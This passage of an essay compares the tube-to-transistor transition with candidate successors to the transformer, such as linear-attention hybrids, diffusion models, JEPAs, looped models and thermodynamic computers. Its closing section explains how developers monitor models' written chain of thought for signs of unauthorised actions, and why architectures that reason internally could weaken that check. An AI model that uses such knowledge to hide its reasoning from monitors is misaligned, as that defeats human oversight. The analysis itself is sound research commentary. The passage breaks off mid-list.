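An engineer could compare a tube and a transistor by feeding them the same signal. Researchers can compare the transformer with another architecture in a similar way, by giving both the same computing power and measuring how well they predict text they have not seen. Byrnes points to a 2020 comparison in which LSTMs and transformers followed different curves. Whole AI systems are harder to compare. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the same model but differed by 37 percentage points because of the harness. LeCun's preferred systems might be better at controlling a robot and worse at writing an essay, and no single test would show which was the better AI.

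Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, claims that mathematical proofs show several of the transformer's faults to be structural. His clearest example is the amount of computation that attention needs. In the standard design, the network compares every piece of text with every other, so *n* pieces need about *n*² comparisons. A thousand pieces need a million, and a million pieces need a trillion. Like the tube's failure rate, this problem gets worse as designers become more ambitious. But it comes from one design for attention, and engineers can make the network compare fewer pieces, whereas tube engineers never managed to make a cathode work cold, as the tube makers' booklet of 1960 had promised they would.

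Dubach also lists hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods. Proofs about hallucination depend heavily on assumptions about what the system can do, and many of those assumptions don't hold for a model that can look up facts or decline to answer.

LeCun has made an argument that is almost the same as the calculation about tubes in computers. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, and never recovers from an error, its chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is

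(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at one in 10,000, the chance of finishing 10,000 steps is 37 percent, and the chance of finishing 50,000 is less than 1 percent. The formula's weak assumption is that errors are permanent. A dead tube stays dead until somebody replaces it, but a model can test its own program and fix mistakes. If it catches 99 percent of its errors, the chance of finishing 10,000 steps rises to 99 percent. The difficulty with long tasks is therefore real, but better training and a better harness can reduce it.

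Interfaces are the part most likely to survive a change of paradigm. Many tubes fitted standard sockets that could not take a transistor, but a transistor radio still had an aerial and a loudspeaker. Most AI products send text to a model and get text back, so a company can often change models without rebuilding everything else. However, a harness tuned to one model may work badly with another.

| What stands in the tube's place | Function that a successor could match | Main defect | Interface |
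|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips | Clear: multiplying large tables of numbers | Heat and the cost of moving data, both from physics | Strong: the same networks can run on new chips |
| Transformer | Clear: predicting text for a given amount of computing | Cost of attention, from the design | Strong: text in, text out |
| Deep learning | Clear only for particular tasks | Disputed; continual learning is the leading candidate | Partial: a successor might need different data and chips |
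| Hand-written rules, with deep learning as the transistor | Clear for tasks such as recognising speech | Every new situation needs another rule | Partial: ordinary software still surrounds the network |

The comparison is therefore closest for the chips, and it becomes looser towards the learning method.

### Silicon and its challengers

The established technology can also win, as silicon did in the semiconductor industry. Silicon replaced germanium in most uses during the 1960s, and engineers soon had candidates to replace silicon.

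Gallium arsenide looked like a better crystal than silicon for making transistors. In a weak electric field, electrons move through it about six times as easily, which should make transistors faster. Seymour Cray, who had compared magnetic amplifiers with transistors in the 1950s, chose it for his Cray-3 supercomputer in the 1980s. His company installed only one Cray-3, at a research centre in Colorado, and went bankrupt in 1995.

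Electron speed was only one of the things that mattered. Gallium arsenide has no natural layer nearly as good as the oxide that silicon's planar process depends on. Holes move through gallium arsenide about twenty times more slowly than electrons, which makes it poorly suited to complementary circuits, a low-power design that needs both electron-based and hole-based transistors. The wafers were also smaller, more brittle and more expensive. As transistors shrank, the electric fields inside them became stronger, and in a strong field gallium arsenide loses much of its speed advantage. It did succeed in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones, where silicon works poorly or not at all.

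IBM's challenger was the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. In the right conditions, current crosses the layer with no voltage, and a small magnetic field or extra current makes a voltage appear within about ten trillionths of a second. IBM spent well over a decade trying to build a computer from these junctions. Like the cryotron, they needed liquid helium. The current depends so strongly on the layer's thickness that a difference of an atom or two mattered, and the early lead-based junctions could fail after repeated cooling and warming. IBM's engineers made good progress with logic circuits but struggled with fast memory. In 1983 the company gave up on the computer because it concluded that silicon would be too close behind by the time the machine was ready.

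Silicon did reach limits of its own. In *A Bitter Lesson*, Edwards compares the transformer's growth with silicon's and notes that clock speeds stalled at around 3 gigahertz about twenty years ago. By then manufacturers had started to improve transistors in other ways, such as by straining the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. They changed a great deal about the transistor but continued to make it from silicon.

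A challenger to an improving technology has a limited time to reach the market. Altman gives figures in *Three Observations* that allow a rough comparison:

- If silicon doubles its performance for the money every 18 months, a challenger that starts with a tenfold advantage loses it in five years.
- If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every 12 months, as Altman claims, the same advantage lasts one year.
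- On the same assumption, a thousandfold advantage lasts three years.

The AI figures probably exaggerate the difficulty. Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, which a successor could use too. A successor would also be under less pressure if it could do something present models cannot do at any price, as Byrnes expects it will.

Deep learning, like silicon, has already absorbed large changes. Researchers replaced the LSTM with the transformer and then trained models to reason step by step before answering, without abandoning gradient descent. Alexander adds that companies will not risk much on a new method while larger models keep improving. If scaling ever stops working, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have and resume progress within months. The tube's history gives some reason to doubt this speed, since ENIAC's operators needed something better more than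 ten years before anyone could buy a transistor computer. Alexander could answer that AI companies already have the computing power a new method would need, and that a new algorithm does not require a new factory.

Deep learning would look more like the tube if every change made within the method failed to fix its central defect. Its difficulty with continual learning is the best test of this, because several sceptics agree on that fault and engineers are already trying to fix it.

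### Probabilities from a single case

None of this yields a probability that deep learning will give way. The transistor is famous because it won, and the odds depend on whether one counts established technologies or challengers. Two of the three established technologies gave way, as the tube and germanium lost their main markets while silicon kept its own. Of the seven challengers, only the transistor and silicon won, while the magnetic amplifier, the parametron, the cryotron, gallium arsenide and the Josephson junction failed in computing. There is no neutral reason to prefer either count, and both leave out the challengers that nobody remembers.

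Alexander tries to avoid the problem with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. In its usual mathematical form, something that has lasted *t* years has a chance of *t* / (*t* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years, so it has a 25 percent chance of ending within *t*/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning is about sixteen years old, which gives the same chance of an advance as important as that within a little over five years.

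The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the starting date. Counting from the multi-layer networks of 1967, which Alexander also lists, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of a successor within about 20 years. Two earlier cases turned out in ways that are not surprising enough to count for or against the rule. In 1940 the triode was about 33 years old, and the rule would have given a 25 percent chance of a successor within 11 years. The transistor arrived in seven. In 1980 the commercial silicon transistor was 26 years old, and the rule would have given it a 36 percent chance of lasting until 2026, which it did.

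A single case can still help people decide what to measure. For tube makers, sales for new equipment were a better guide than total sales. Calculations of how often a large computer would break down gave engineers a better reason to expect change than any count of past inventions could have. The history of silicon is a reason to also check whether engineers can reduce a defect without giving up the method. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would check this directly for deep learning. If a model trained without linear algebra learned it from textbooks and then extended it, his most specific argument for a new method would fail. If models kept failing even as they grew larger and their developers gave them better memory, deep learning would look more like the tube.

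## Present candidates to succeed the transformer or deep learning

Several of the largest language models with downloadable weights use the transformer's standard attention in only about a quarter of their layers. The other layers use a method that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. These hybrids are more developed than any other candidate to succeed the transformer. They also reduce a defect whose size engineers can calculate, much as engineers could once calculate how often a large tube computer would break down.

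### The memory that attention uses

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each attention layer produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information that later ones can take from it. To write the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. The computer keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again each time.

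An example transformer has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values). Each key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

- One token needs 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 numbers, where the final 2 covers the key and the value. That makes 65,536 numbers, or 128 KiB.
- A context of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 16 GiB.
- A hybrid with full attention in one layer out of four stores keys and values for only eight layers, so it needs 4 GiB. Its other 24 layers have a state of fixed size, which adds 24 MiB if each takes 1 MiB.

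A model of this shape might have eight billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each. On a chip with 80 GB of memory, the remaining 64 GB would hold three novel-length contexts for the transformer or 14 for the hybrid. The chip also has to read the whole cache for every token it writes, so a smaller cache makes writing faster. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) calls memory capacity the usual constraint on running such models, because the cache grows with every token and every simultaneous request.

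Real hybrids save about as much memory. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers have a fixed state of 1 MiB, while each full-attention layer needs 256 MiB at about the same context length, according to *HYPIC* (2026). The total is therefore about 2.5 GiB, instead of the 10 GiB that 40 full-attention layers would need.

The memory saving depends on the length of the text. *Kimi K3*, an explanation by SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, describes the Chinese model Kimi K3 as having 69 layers with a fixed state and 24 with full attention. On each chip, the model stores 27 KB per token plus a fixed 54 MB, whereas full attention in every layer would take 105 KB per token. At a million tokens, that is about 27 GB against 105 GB. Below about 700 tokens, or roughly a page, the hybrid uses more memory, so it saves none for someone who only asks short questions.

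### Linear attention, state-space models and their hybrids

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a single table of numbers, *S*. When a token arrives, the network multiplies its key *k* by its value *v* to make a small table and adds that to the running total:

*S* = *k*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *k*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying *S* by a query that points in the same direction as one of the keys returns that key's value, plus part of the value of any other key that isn't perpendicular to it. If two keys are 60 degrees apart, looking up one returns its own value plus half of the other's. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can all be perpendicular to one another, so some values will inevitably mix in a long text.

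Newer versions manage the mixing better. Under the delta rule, the network first looks up what *S* already holds for the new key and then writes only the difference:

*S*(new) = *S* + *βk*(*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

When *β* is 1 and the key has standard length, the new value replaces the old one. If the heroine of a story moves from Leeds to York, simple addition leaves a blend of the two towns, while the delta rule can replace Leeds with York. Kimi's version also gradually weakens old entries, at rates the network sets as it processes the text.

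State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry a fixed-size state from token to token, though their designers started from different mathematics. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* reports that early ones handled very long texts but were weaker at learning a task from a few examples. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) finds that linear attention was similarly weak at selecting exact tokens, which limited its use in products such as code completion. Designers therefore keep some layers of full attention to look up tokens precisely.

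In the fairest published comparison, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a hybrid outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid had 48 billion weights, of which it used 3 billion for any one token. It did better on every task the researchers tried, scoring 51.0 to the full-attention model's 47.2 in one comparison. It also cut the cache by up to 75 percent and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The researchers work for Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, so they had an interest in the result, but they released the trained models for others to test.

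On 30 October 2025, the day they submitted their paper, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, explained why it had returned to full attention. It had used linear attention in earlier models, but its M2 used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) wrote that efficient attention still had some way to go before it could definitively beat full attention in a real industrial system. Its engineers had tried both linear attention and sliding-window attention, in which a layer processes only recent tokens. At larger scale, both versions did much worse at combining information from different parts of a long document, according to VentureBeat.

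MiniMax's experience is the best evidence against hybrids, but Kimi K3 has since weakened it. K3 came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (codepointer, August 2026) reports that it scored 57.1 on an independent index of model ability, behind Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. A hybrid can therefore come close to the best systems. But nobody has published a version of K3 with full attention throughout, so it is unclear how much the hybrid design contributed. Kimi (2026) claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous model, K2, but attributes it to several changes together, including better training and data.

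Other companies use hybrids to make models cheaper to run. IBM reports memory savings of up to 70 percent with its Granite 4.0 models, so a business can use one high-end chip for work that used to need several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a Mamba hybrid with up to about six times the output of a comparable model. According to gmagazine, it had 5.9 times the output of GLM-5.1 but only 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, and NVIDIA ran its own model on different software from the others. The Qwen3.5 models are also hybrids, so the hybrid design could explain most of the larger margin over GLM-5.1, but the difference in software makes this hard to judge.

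These changes affect only part of the architecture. Gradient descent, the rest of the network and the exchange of text with the user stay the same. Zhang and colleagues call their method a "drop-in replacement" for full attention, which the transistor never was for the tube. Engineers can also convert a finished transformer by replacing most of its attention layers and training it a little more. One such project, LoLCATs, used 454 hours of high-end chip time for a conversion, which would cost less than $1,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats choosing which attention layers to keep as a separate problem.

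Full attention is improving as well. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that compressing the keys and values in Ring-2.5-1T shrinks the cache about 4.5-fold, and that the hybrid design shrinks it another eightfold. Sparse attention, which MiniMax chose for its M3, keeps the cache but reads only the entries that seem relevant. Finding them can take a lot of computation, because in the version by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a small selector still compares every query with every key. SoylentNews (2026) reports that the start-up Subquadratic claims to have removed that step and to run 52 times as fast as full attention at a million tokens. The company has not released its weights, so outsiders cannot easily check this. If the claim is true, attention may lose its main defect without being replaced.

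### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and need a full pass through the network for each. A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens, fills in many of them at once, and improves the result over several passes. The most common kind is trained to guess tokens that have been hidden in real text.

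The method is fast only if a few passes are enough. *UNIFUSION* (2026) timed a small model converted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on passages of 512 tokens. The converted model was 17 times as fast as the original with 16 passes, four times as fast with 64, and barely faster with 256.

Those tests also served one request at a time, which favors diffusion. A chip that writes one token for one user spends most of each pass fetching weights from memory. Diffusion uses the idle computing capacity to work on more of the same user's tokens, but an autoregressive model can use it to serve other users. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), the autoregressive models produced more text in total than the diffusion models when many requests ran together. Diffusion is therefore best suited to people who need one answer immediately, for example from a voice assistant.

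Diffusion models have also taken more computing to train. Earlier researchers found that they needed 16 to 23 times as much as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) claims to have lowered the 16-fold figure substantially. It also cites a study in which diffusion models eventually outperformed autoregressive ones when both were trained many times on the same limited amount of text. That could matter if developers run short of new text.

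The start-up Inception already sells a diffusion model. Its own figures for Mercury 2, which The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reproduced in February 2026, compare it with small models from Google and Anthropic:

| | Mercury 2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer (seconds) | 1.7 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
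| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 74 | 90 | 67 |
| Programming (LCB) | 67 | 91 | 62 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 91 | 78 | 84 |
| Tasks with tools (TAU) | 53 | 80 | 55 |

Mercury roughly matched Haiku at more than ten times the speed, but scored lower than Gemini on three of the four tests. In September, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* claimed a 40 percent gain in intelligence and still compared the new model with rivals' cheaper models.

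Diffusion would replace token-by-token generation, but it can keep the transformer. LLaDA, a well-known diffusion language model, uses a transformer, as *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) explains. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether diffusion can make models more intelligent or only faster. Faster generation could help indirectly, since a model that reasons in text could try more lines of reasoning in the time it has to answer.

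### World models that predict summaries

Yann LeCun's candidate is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts the next video frame in full spends much of its capacity on details such as moving leaves, which don't matter for planning. A JEPA predicts only a summary of what will happen. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses one to plan a robot's movements, and trains it to make this error small:

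‖*P*(*E*(*o*), *a*) − *E*(*o*′)‖²

The encoder *E* turns what the robot observes, *o*, into a list of numbers. The predictor *P* takes that list and an action *a* and predicts the list for the next observation, *o*′. An encoder that gave the same list for every observation would produce no prediction error but be useless, so a second term in the training penalises this. To plan, the program tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

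The published results come mainly from video and robotics. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, from LeCun's former group at Meta, plans an action in about 16 seconds, while a planner that generates pixels needs about four minutes. Sixteen seconds per action is still slow for a robot. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that another version with 1.6 billion weights matched the best 2-billion-weight models at understanding images and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. Neither result shows whether such a system could do the work of a large language model.

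LeCun's company AMI has no product yet. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in March 2026 that it was starting with fundamental research, as Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports. In September a colleague said AMI was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

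A JEPA changes what the network learns to predict and perhaps the whole system around it, but researchers still train it by gradient descent. The label "world model" is even less specific. *Atlas* (2026) is also a world model, and World Labs describes it as an "autoregressive diffusion transformer".

### Thermodynamic computers

A more radical proposal would replace the digital chip. Digital circuits spend energy making sure that each bit is definitely 0 or 1, and a program that needs randomness then has to calculate it. A thermodynamic computer lets electrical noise do that work. One design uses p-bits, which flicker between 0 and 1. If the weighted signals from its neighbours add up to *x*, a p-bit is 1 with a probability of

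1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The chance is 50 percent at *x* = 0 and 95 percent at *x* = 3. Engineers choose the weights so that the flickering p-bits settle into useful patterns, such as images.

*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which some tasks use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of the energy they would need on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI, but it runs all its own demonstrations in software. Such estimates also depend heavily on how efficient the GPU is assumed to be. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) measured about 3.6 billion random samples per joule on a GPU under ideal conditions, while the ranges it collected from earlier publications work out at between 0.1 and 1.5 billion. Using the lowest of those figures instead of the measured one would make a new device's advantage look nearly 30 times larger.

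A complete system also has parts that don't use noise to compute. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) estimates 5.9 microjoules per image for a design that also uses special hardware for the final decoding. Running the decoder on a GPU instead raises energy use to the millijoule scale, at least a hundred times as much.

Even thermodynamic computing keeps gradient descent. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) trains a digital model of the machine and proposes copying the result to hardware. None of the four candidates would therefore replace deep learning as a method of learning. Steven Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm cannot be scored until someone discovers it.

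### Five signs to track

The transistor's history suggests what an observer should measure:

- Look for a use where the old method's defect costs more than the new one's faults, as battery costs did in hearing aids. In AI, this means customers who keep paying for very long contexts or instant replies after the novelty has worn off.
- Look for products that combine old and new, as the first transistor hearing aid and the hybrid television sets did.
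- Track the cost of work of the same quality, since transistors spread as they became cheaper.
- Count the newcomer's share of new systems, preferably weighted by the computing used to train them, and leave out those already in service. Repairs hid the tube's decline for years.
- Compare the sales of new firms with those of established ones, which had lost the lead in semiconductors by 1959.

| Candidate | Use that suits it | Combined products | Fall in cost | Share of new systems | New firms' sales |
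|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-attention and state-space hybrids | Yes: long texts, small servers | Yes | Partial: memory falls, but no data on price at equal quality | Rising among open models; no data for closed ones | No data; several developers are established firms |
| Diffusion language models | Probably: instant replies | Yes: transformers inside | Partial: low prices, doubtful savings with many users | No data; few products | No data |
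| JEPA world models | In research only | In research only | No data | No commercial systems | No product |
| Thermodynamic computers | In simulation only | Proposed | Estimates only | None for AI products | None for AI products |

Hybrid models score best, but most clearly on the weakest sign. Transistors replaced tubes in hearing aids soon after the first hybrid hearing aid appeared, whereas tubes stayed in television sets for years. Hybrid models could likewise keep a few layers of full attention permanently.

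The most useful missing number is the share of new systems that are hybrids. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that a growing number of flagship open models are, but gives no percentage. Any count would also depend on the definition of a hybrid. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b uses full attention in 18 of its 36 layers and a sliding window in the rest, which *HySparse* (2026) counts as hybrid attention. Someone looking for a successor to attention might reasonably exclude it, because a sliding window is ordinary attention limited to nearby tokens. The leading closed models are even harder to count, since their developers seldom publish such details.

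Prices have not yet fallen the way transistor prices did. Kimi charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so its savings may have gone into a larger model and longer contexts. Inception kept its regular output price at 75 cents from Mercury 2 to Mercury 2.5, which it says is the better model. It launched 2.5 at an 80 percent discount, but that price, like the low price Texas Instruments charged for the transistors in the first pocket radio, is not a reliable guide to what the product costs to make.

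Costs can be compared fairly only between models of equal quality. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes a "post-transformer" model from the company Pathway that solved almost 30 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. But many models score far higher on that test, and nobody yet knows what Pathway's method would cost at their level.

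### How long old and new might coexist

Tubes and transistors coexisted for so long because designers were slow to adopt transistors everywhere and old equipment went on needing tubes.

AI should largely avoid the wait for old equipment to wear out. A television might stay in use for ten years and need spare parts, but AI models need no such parts and are replaced quickly. Inception replaced its main model after seven months, and MiniMax was preparing M3 about seven months after M2. Switching is also easy when models share an interface. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists Mercury 2, a diffusion model, as compatible with OpenAI's interface, so a programmer can try it without rewriting a whole product. Kimi warns that K3 can become unstable if it takes over a session that another model began, but users can switch between jobs instead, so this should not delay adoption for years.

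The delay in adopting new designs may not shrink as much. Researchers proposed linear attention for transformers in 2020, and six years later even K3 keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers. The transformer displaced the LSTM in most language research within about three years. It made better use of the GPUs that laboratories already owned, while linear attention mainly saves memory on long texts.

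Designers still adapt new methods to existing chips. Moonshot's engineers limited how quickly K3's state can fade partly so that the whole calculation would run on Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's chips that multiply tables of numbers. Software has to be adapted too. Two users who start from the same document can share a cache that only grows, but linear attention overwrites its state, so SGLang had to give each user a private copy. The project had this ready for K3's release, which suggests that software delays a new architecture by months at most. A thermodynamic computer would also need factories and programming tools, and it could easily coexist with digital chips for as long as tubes did with transistors.

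The largest obstacle for a new architecture is probably the amount of computing needed to prove that it works at full scale. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use times the number of tokens. The comparison that favoured the hybrid used 1.4 trillion tokens and models with 3 billion weights in use, according to SGLang's *Kimi Linear* page. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens with 55 billion weights in use, which took about 260 times as much computing. A company that wanted a fair test at that size would have to train two such models and might discard one. MiniMax's trouble at larger scale is a good reason not to rely on the small test alone.

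AI systems now do some of the engineering. Kimi reports that an early K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the short programs that run a model's basic operations on a chip. This makes a new method easier to adopt, but it also helps the old one. Kimi's test tasks included kernels for both linear and full attention. K3 also designed a small chip in 48 hours, though only in simulation and for a tiny model. Researchers still need to test a new method in a large training run.

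If an architecture beats full attention at the largest scale, it seems reasonable to guess that most new models would use it within two to four years, and that the old ones would be out of service a year or two later. This guess is based mainly on how quickly the LSTM was replaced and how quickly companies now retire models. It could be far too short if the best design needs both kinds of attention.

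## How much of today's AI knowledge would survive a successor

As with tube-era knowledge, most knowledge of AI would probably survive better the further it is from the part that changes. The main exception is reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. That reasoning is ordinary text, but it is useful as a check largely because of how information moves inside a transformer.

AI developers can also convert a trained transformer into some of its possible successors and keep much of what it learned, an option electronics firms lacked because they could not turn a finished tube into a transistor.

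### Converting trained models

Engineers convert a transformer into a linear-attention hybrid by training the new model to imitate the old one. *LT2* (2026) describes a two-stage method for a small model with 24 layers. Each new layer first learns to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, using 100 million tokens of short text. The engineers then restore full attention in six layers and train the whole model to match the original's predictions on 600 million tokens of long text. The two stages use 700 million tokens in total, a two-thousandth of the 1.4 trillion that Moonshot used in its test of Kimi Linear, though the models differ in size.

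*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that two trained models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, could still retrieve and reason after 75 percent of their full-attention layers were replaced. Earlier attempts to replace every full-attention layer often made models worse, according to *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025).

The process is still "brittle", according to *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026). A linear layer needs settings that the original layer didn't have, such as how quickly old information should fade, so copying the teacher's weights does not supply them. Estimating those settings from the teacher's attention patterns cut the training needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

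Some tests can miss the damage. In the KL-guided study, a converted model whose layers could each look at only 16 tokens still did well on commonsense questions, so such questions are a poor check on whether a model can find one fact in a long document. Conversion may also weaken a model's instruction-following and alignment, which developers train into it after it has learned from raw text. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) acknowledges this about its own models and calls it a common shortcoming of existing methods. A company that converted a model would have to repeat its safety tests, and probably some of the training.

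Converting a transformer to a diffusion model requires a bigger change. A transformer's output at each position predicts the next token, while a masked diffusion model's output predicts the hidden token at that position, so converters have to shift the outputs by one place. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) traces the method from DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA, early conversions of GPT and Llama models, to later ones such as Dream. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scaled it up to 100 billion weights, training the model on larger and larger blocks until it could fill in a whole sequence. It is harder to tell how much these models lose in the conversion. *UNIFUSION*, for example, reports that its converted GPT-2 models beat other diffusion models on several tests, but this result doesn't show how they compare with the originals.

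Another possible successor, the looped transformer, attracted wide attention in September 2026. It passes each token's internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next token, which adds computation without adding weights. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, the developers of one small looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, found that training it from scratch worked better than converting an already trained transformer.

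### Scaling laws, data and legal thresholds

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predicts how well a larger run will do. A common form is

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *E* is the error that no amount of computing removes, and *A* and *α* are fitted constants.

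This method works for other architectures. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models match autoregressive ones at scale. It also extrapolates that diffusion models might do better in very large runs, because their *E* is lower. The old constants do not carry over, though, and new ones are easy to get wrong. Suppose two methods have the same *E* and *α*, and *α* is 0.05. If one needs 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, its *A* is only 15 percent higher, because 16^0.05 is 1.15. An error of 5 percent in *A* would change the 16-fold figure by a factor of 2.7, so details of measurement matter a lot. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* had to correct both how earlier researchers counted operations and how they read the compute multiple off the fitted curves.

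Estimates of the savings from looped transformers also vary. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reports savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that kept computing per token, total weights and cache size about equal and estimated a saving of 6.8 to 18 percent in training. The smaller estimate is more believable as a general rule, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 different layers.

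Text data and most existing tests would carry over to any successor that reads and writes text. A JEPA that learned from video would need different data, and a written exam couldn't test it.

Some laws depend on the old relationship between computing and ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and California's law on frontier models uses 10^26. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in use per token, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion weights in use and 20 trillion tokens, took about 6.6 × 10^24. A change of method would shift what the European threshold catches:

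- A looped model with SMELT's savings could match a 10^25 transformer with 8.2 to 9.3 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.
- A diffusion model with a 16-fold disadvantage would need 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match a 10^24 transformer, so the presumption would apply to it even though it was much weaker than other models at the threshold.
- A thermodynamic computer gets its random samples from electrical noise, and it is unclear how anyone would count those as operations.

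Regulators could cope with the looped model by adjusting the threshold, but a learning method a thousand times as efficient would make the threshold nearly useless.

### Software and chips

Software for running today's models does not always fully support a new design, even when both kinds of model take in and produce text. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has a trained gate that can stop the looping early. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) note in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, does not support this. Every token run through vLLM therefore goes through every loop, and the gate saves no computation.

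Today's chips would suit most candidate successors, because hybrids, looped models, diffusion models and JEPAs all multiply large tables of numbers. They differ more in how much memory they need. For example, a looped model creates new keys and values on each pass, so running 22 layers twice takes as large a cache as running 44 ordinary layers once.

### Interpretability and training for desired behaviour

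Interpretability researchers try to infer what a network is doing from its internal numbers. One common tool, the logit lens, passes the numbers from an intermediate layer to the network's final output stage to see which word the network would predict at that point. In an ordinary transformer the result is approximate, because the output stage was trained only on numbers from the final layer. The tool works better on a looped model, because every loop ends at the point where the output stage takes its input.

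*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) used this to follow eight looped models from four families, loop by loop. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in an answer were settled after the first loop. More loops did not always help. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, and when the researchers ran the smaller base model with six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5 to 58 percent.

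Other tools broke down, including the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change inside the network affects its output. Work on the lens found that it failed at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked across only about two loops in Huginn, another looped model.

Findings did not always transfer between looped models either. Ouro and LoopUS receive the prompt only once, and random noise four times the size of the starting state reduced their output to broken or unrelated text. The other three designs receive the prompt again on every loop and were largely unaffected by noise fifty times that size. As with Teal's crystals, the research strategy carried over better than the details.

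Researchers have also tried existing tools on diffusion models. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into features that a person may be able to name. But all of these models still produce words. A JEPA also has internal numbers to examine, but no output stage that turns them into words, so researchers would have to find another way to work out what they mean.

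Training for desired behaviour depends on text even more. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, then adjust it with examples, ratings and rewards. The second stage can be fairly short because the model has already learned what people usually mean by a request. Developers can train hybrids, looped models and diffusion models in the same way. A system that learned mainly from its own actions would start without knowing what people usually mean, so its developers would have to specify in more detail what they wanted.

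### Monitoring written reasoning

Leading models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs that a model is about to do something unauthorised. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends the practice but warns that it might not last. It gives two reasons why the text can be revealing. On hard enough tasks, models have to think in writing because of how a transformer works. They also tend to do so when they don't need to, although training could change this habit.

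Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To get a result from the top back to the bottom, the model has to write it down as a token and then read it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another before something appears in writing:

- A transformer with 48 layers can take at most 48 such steps before it writes a token.
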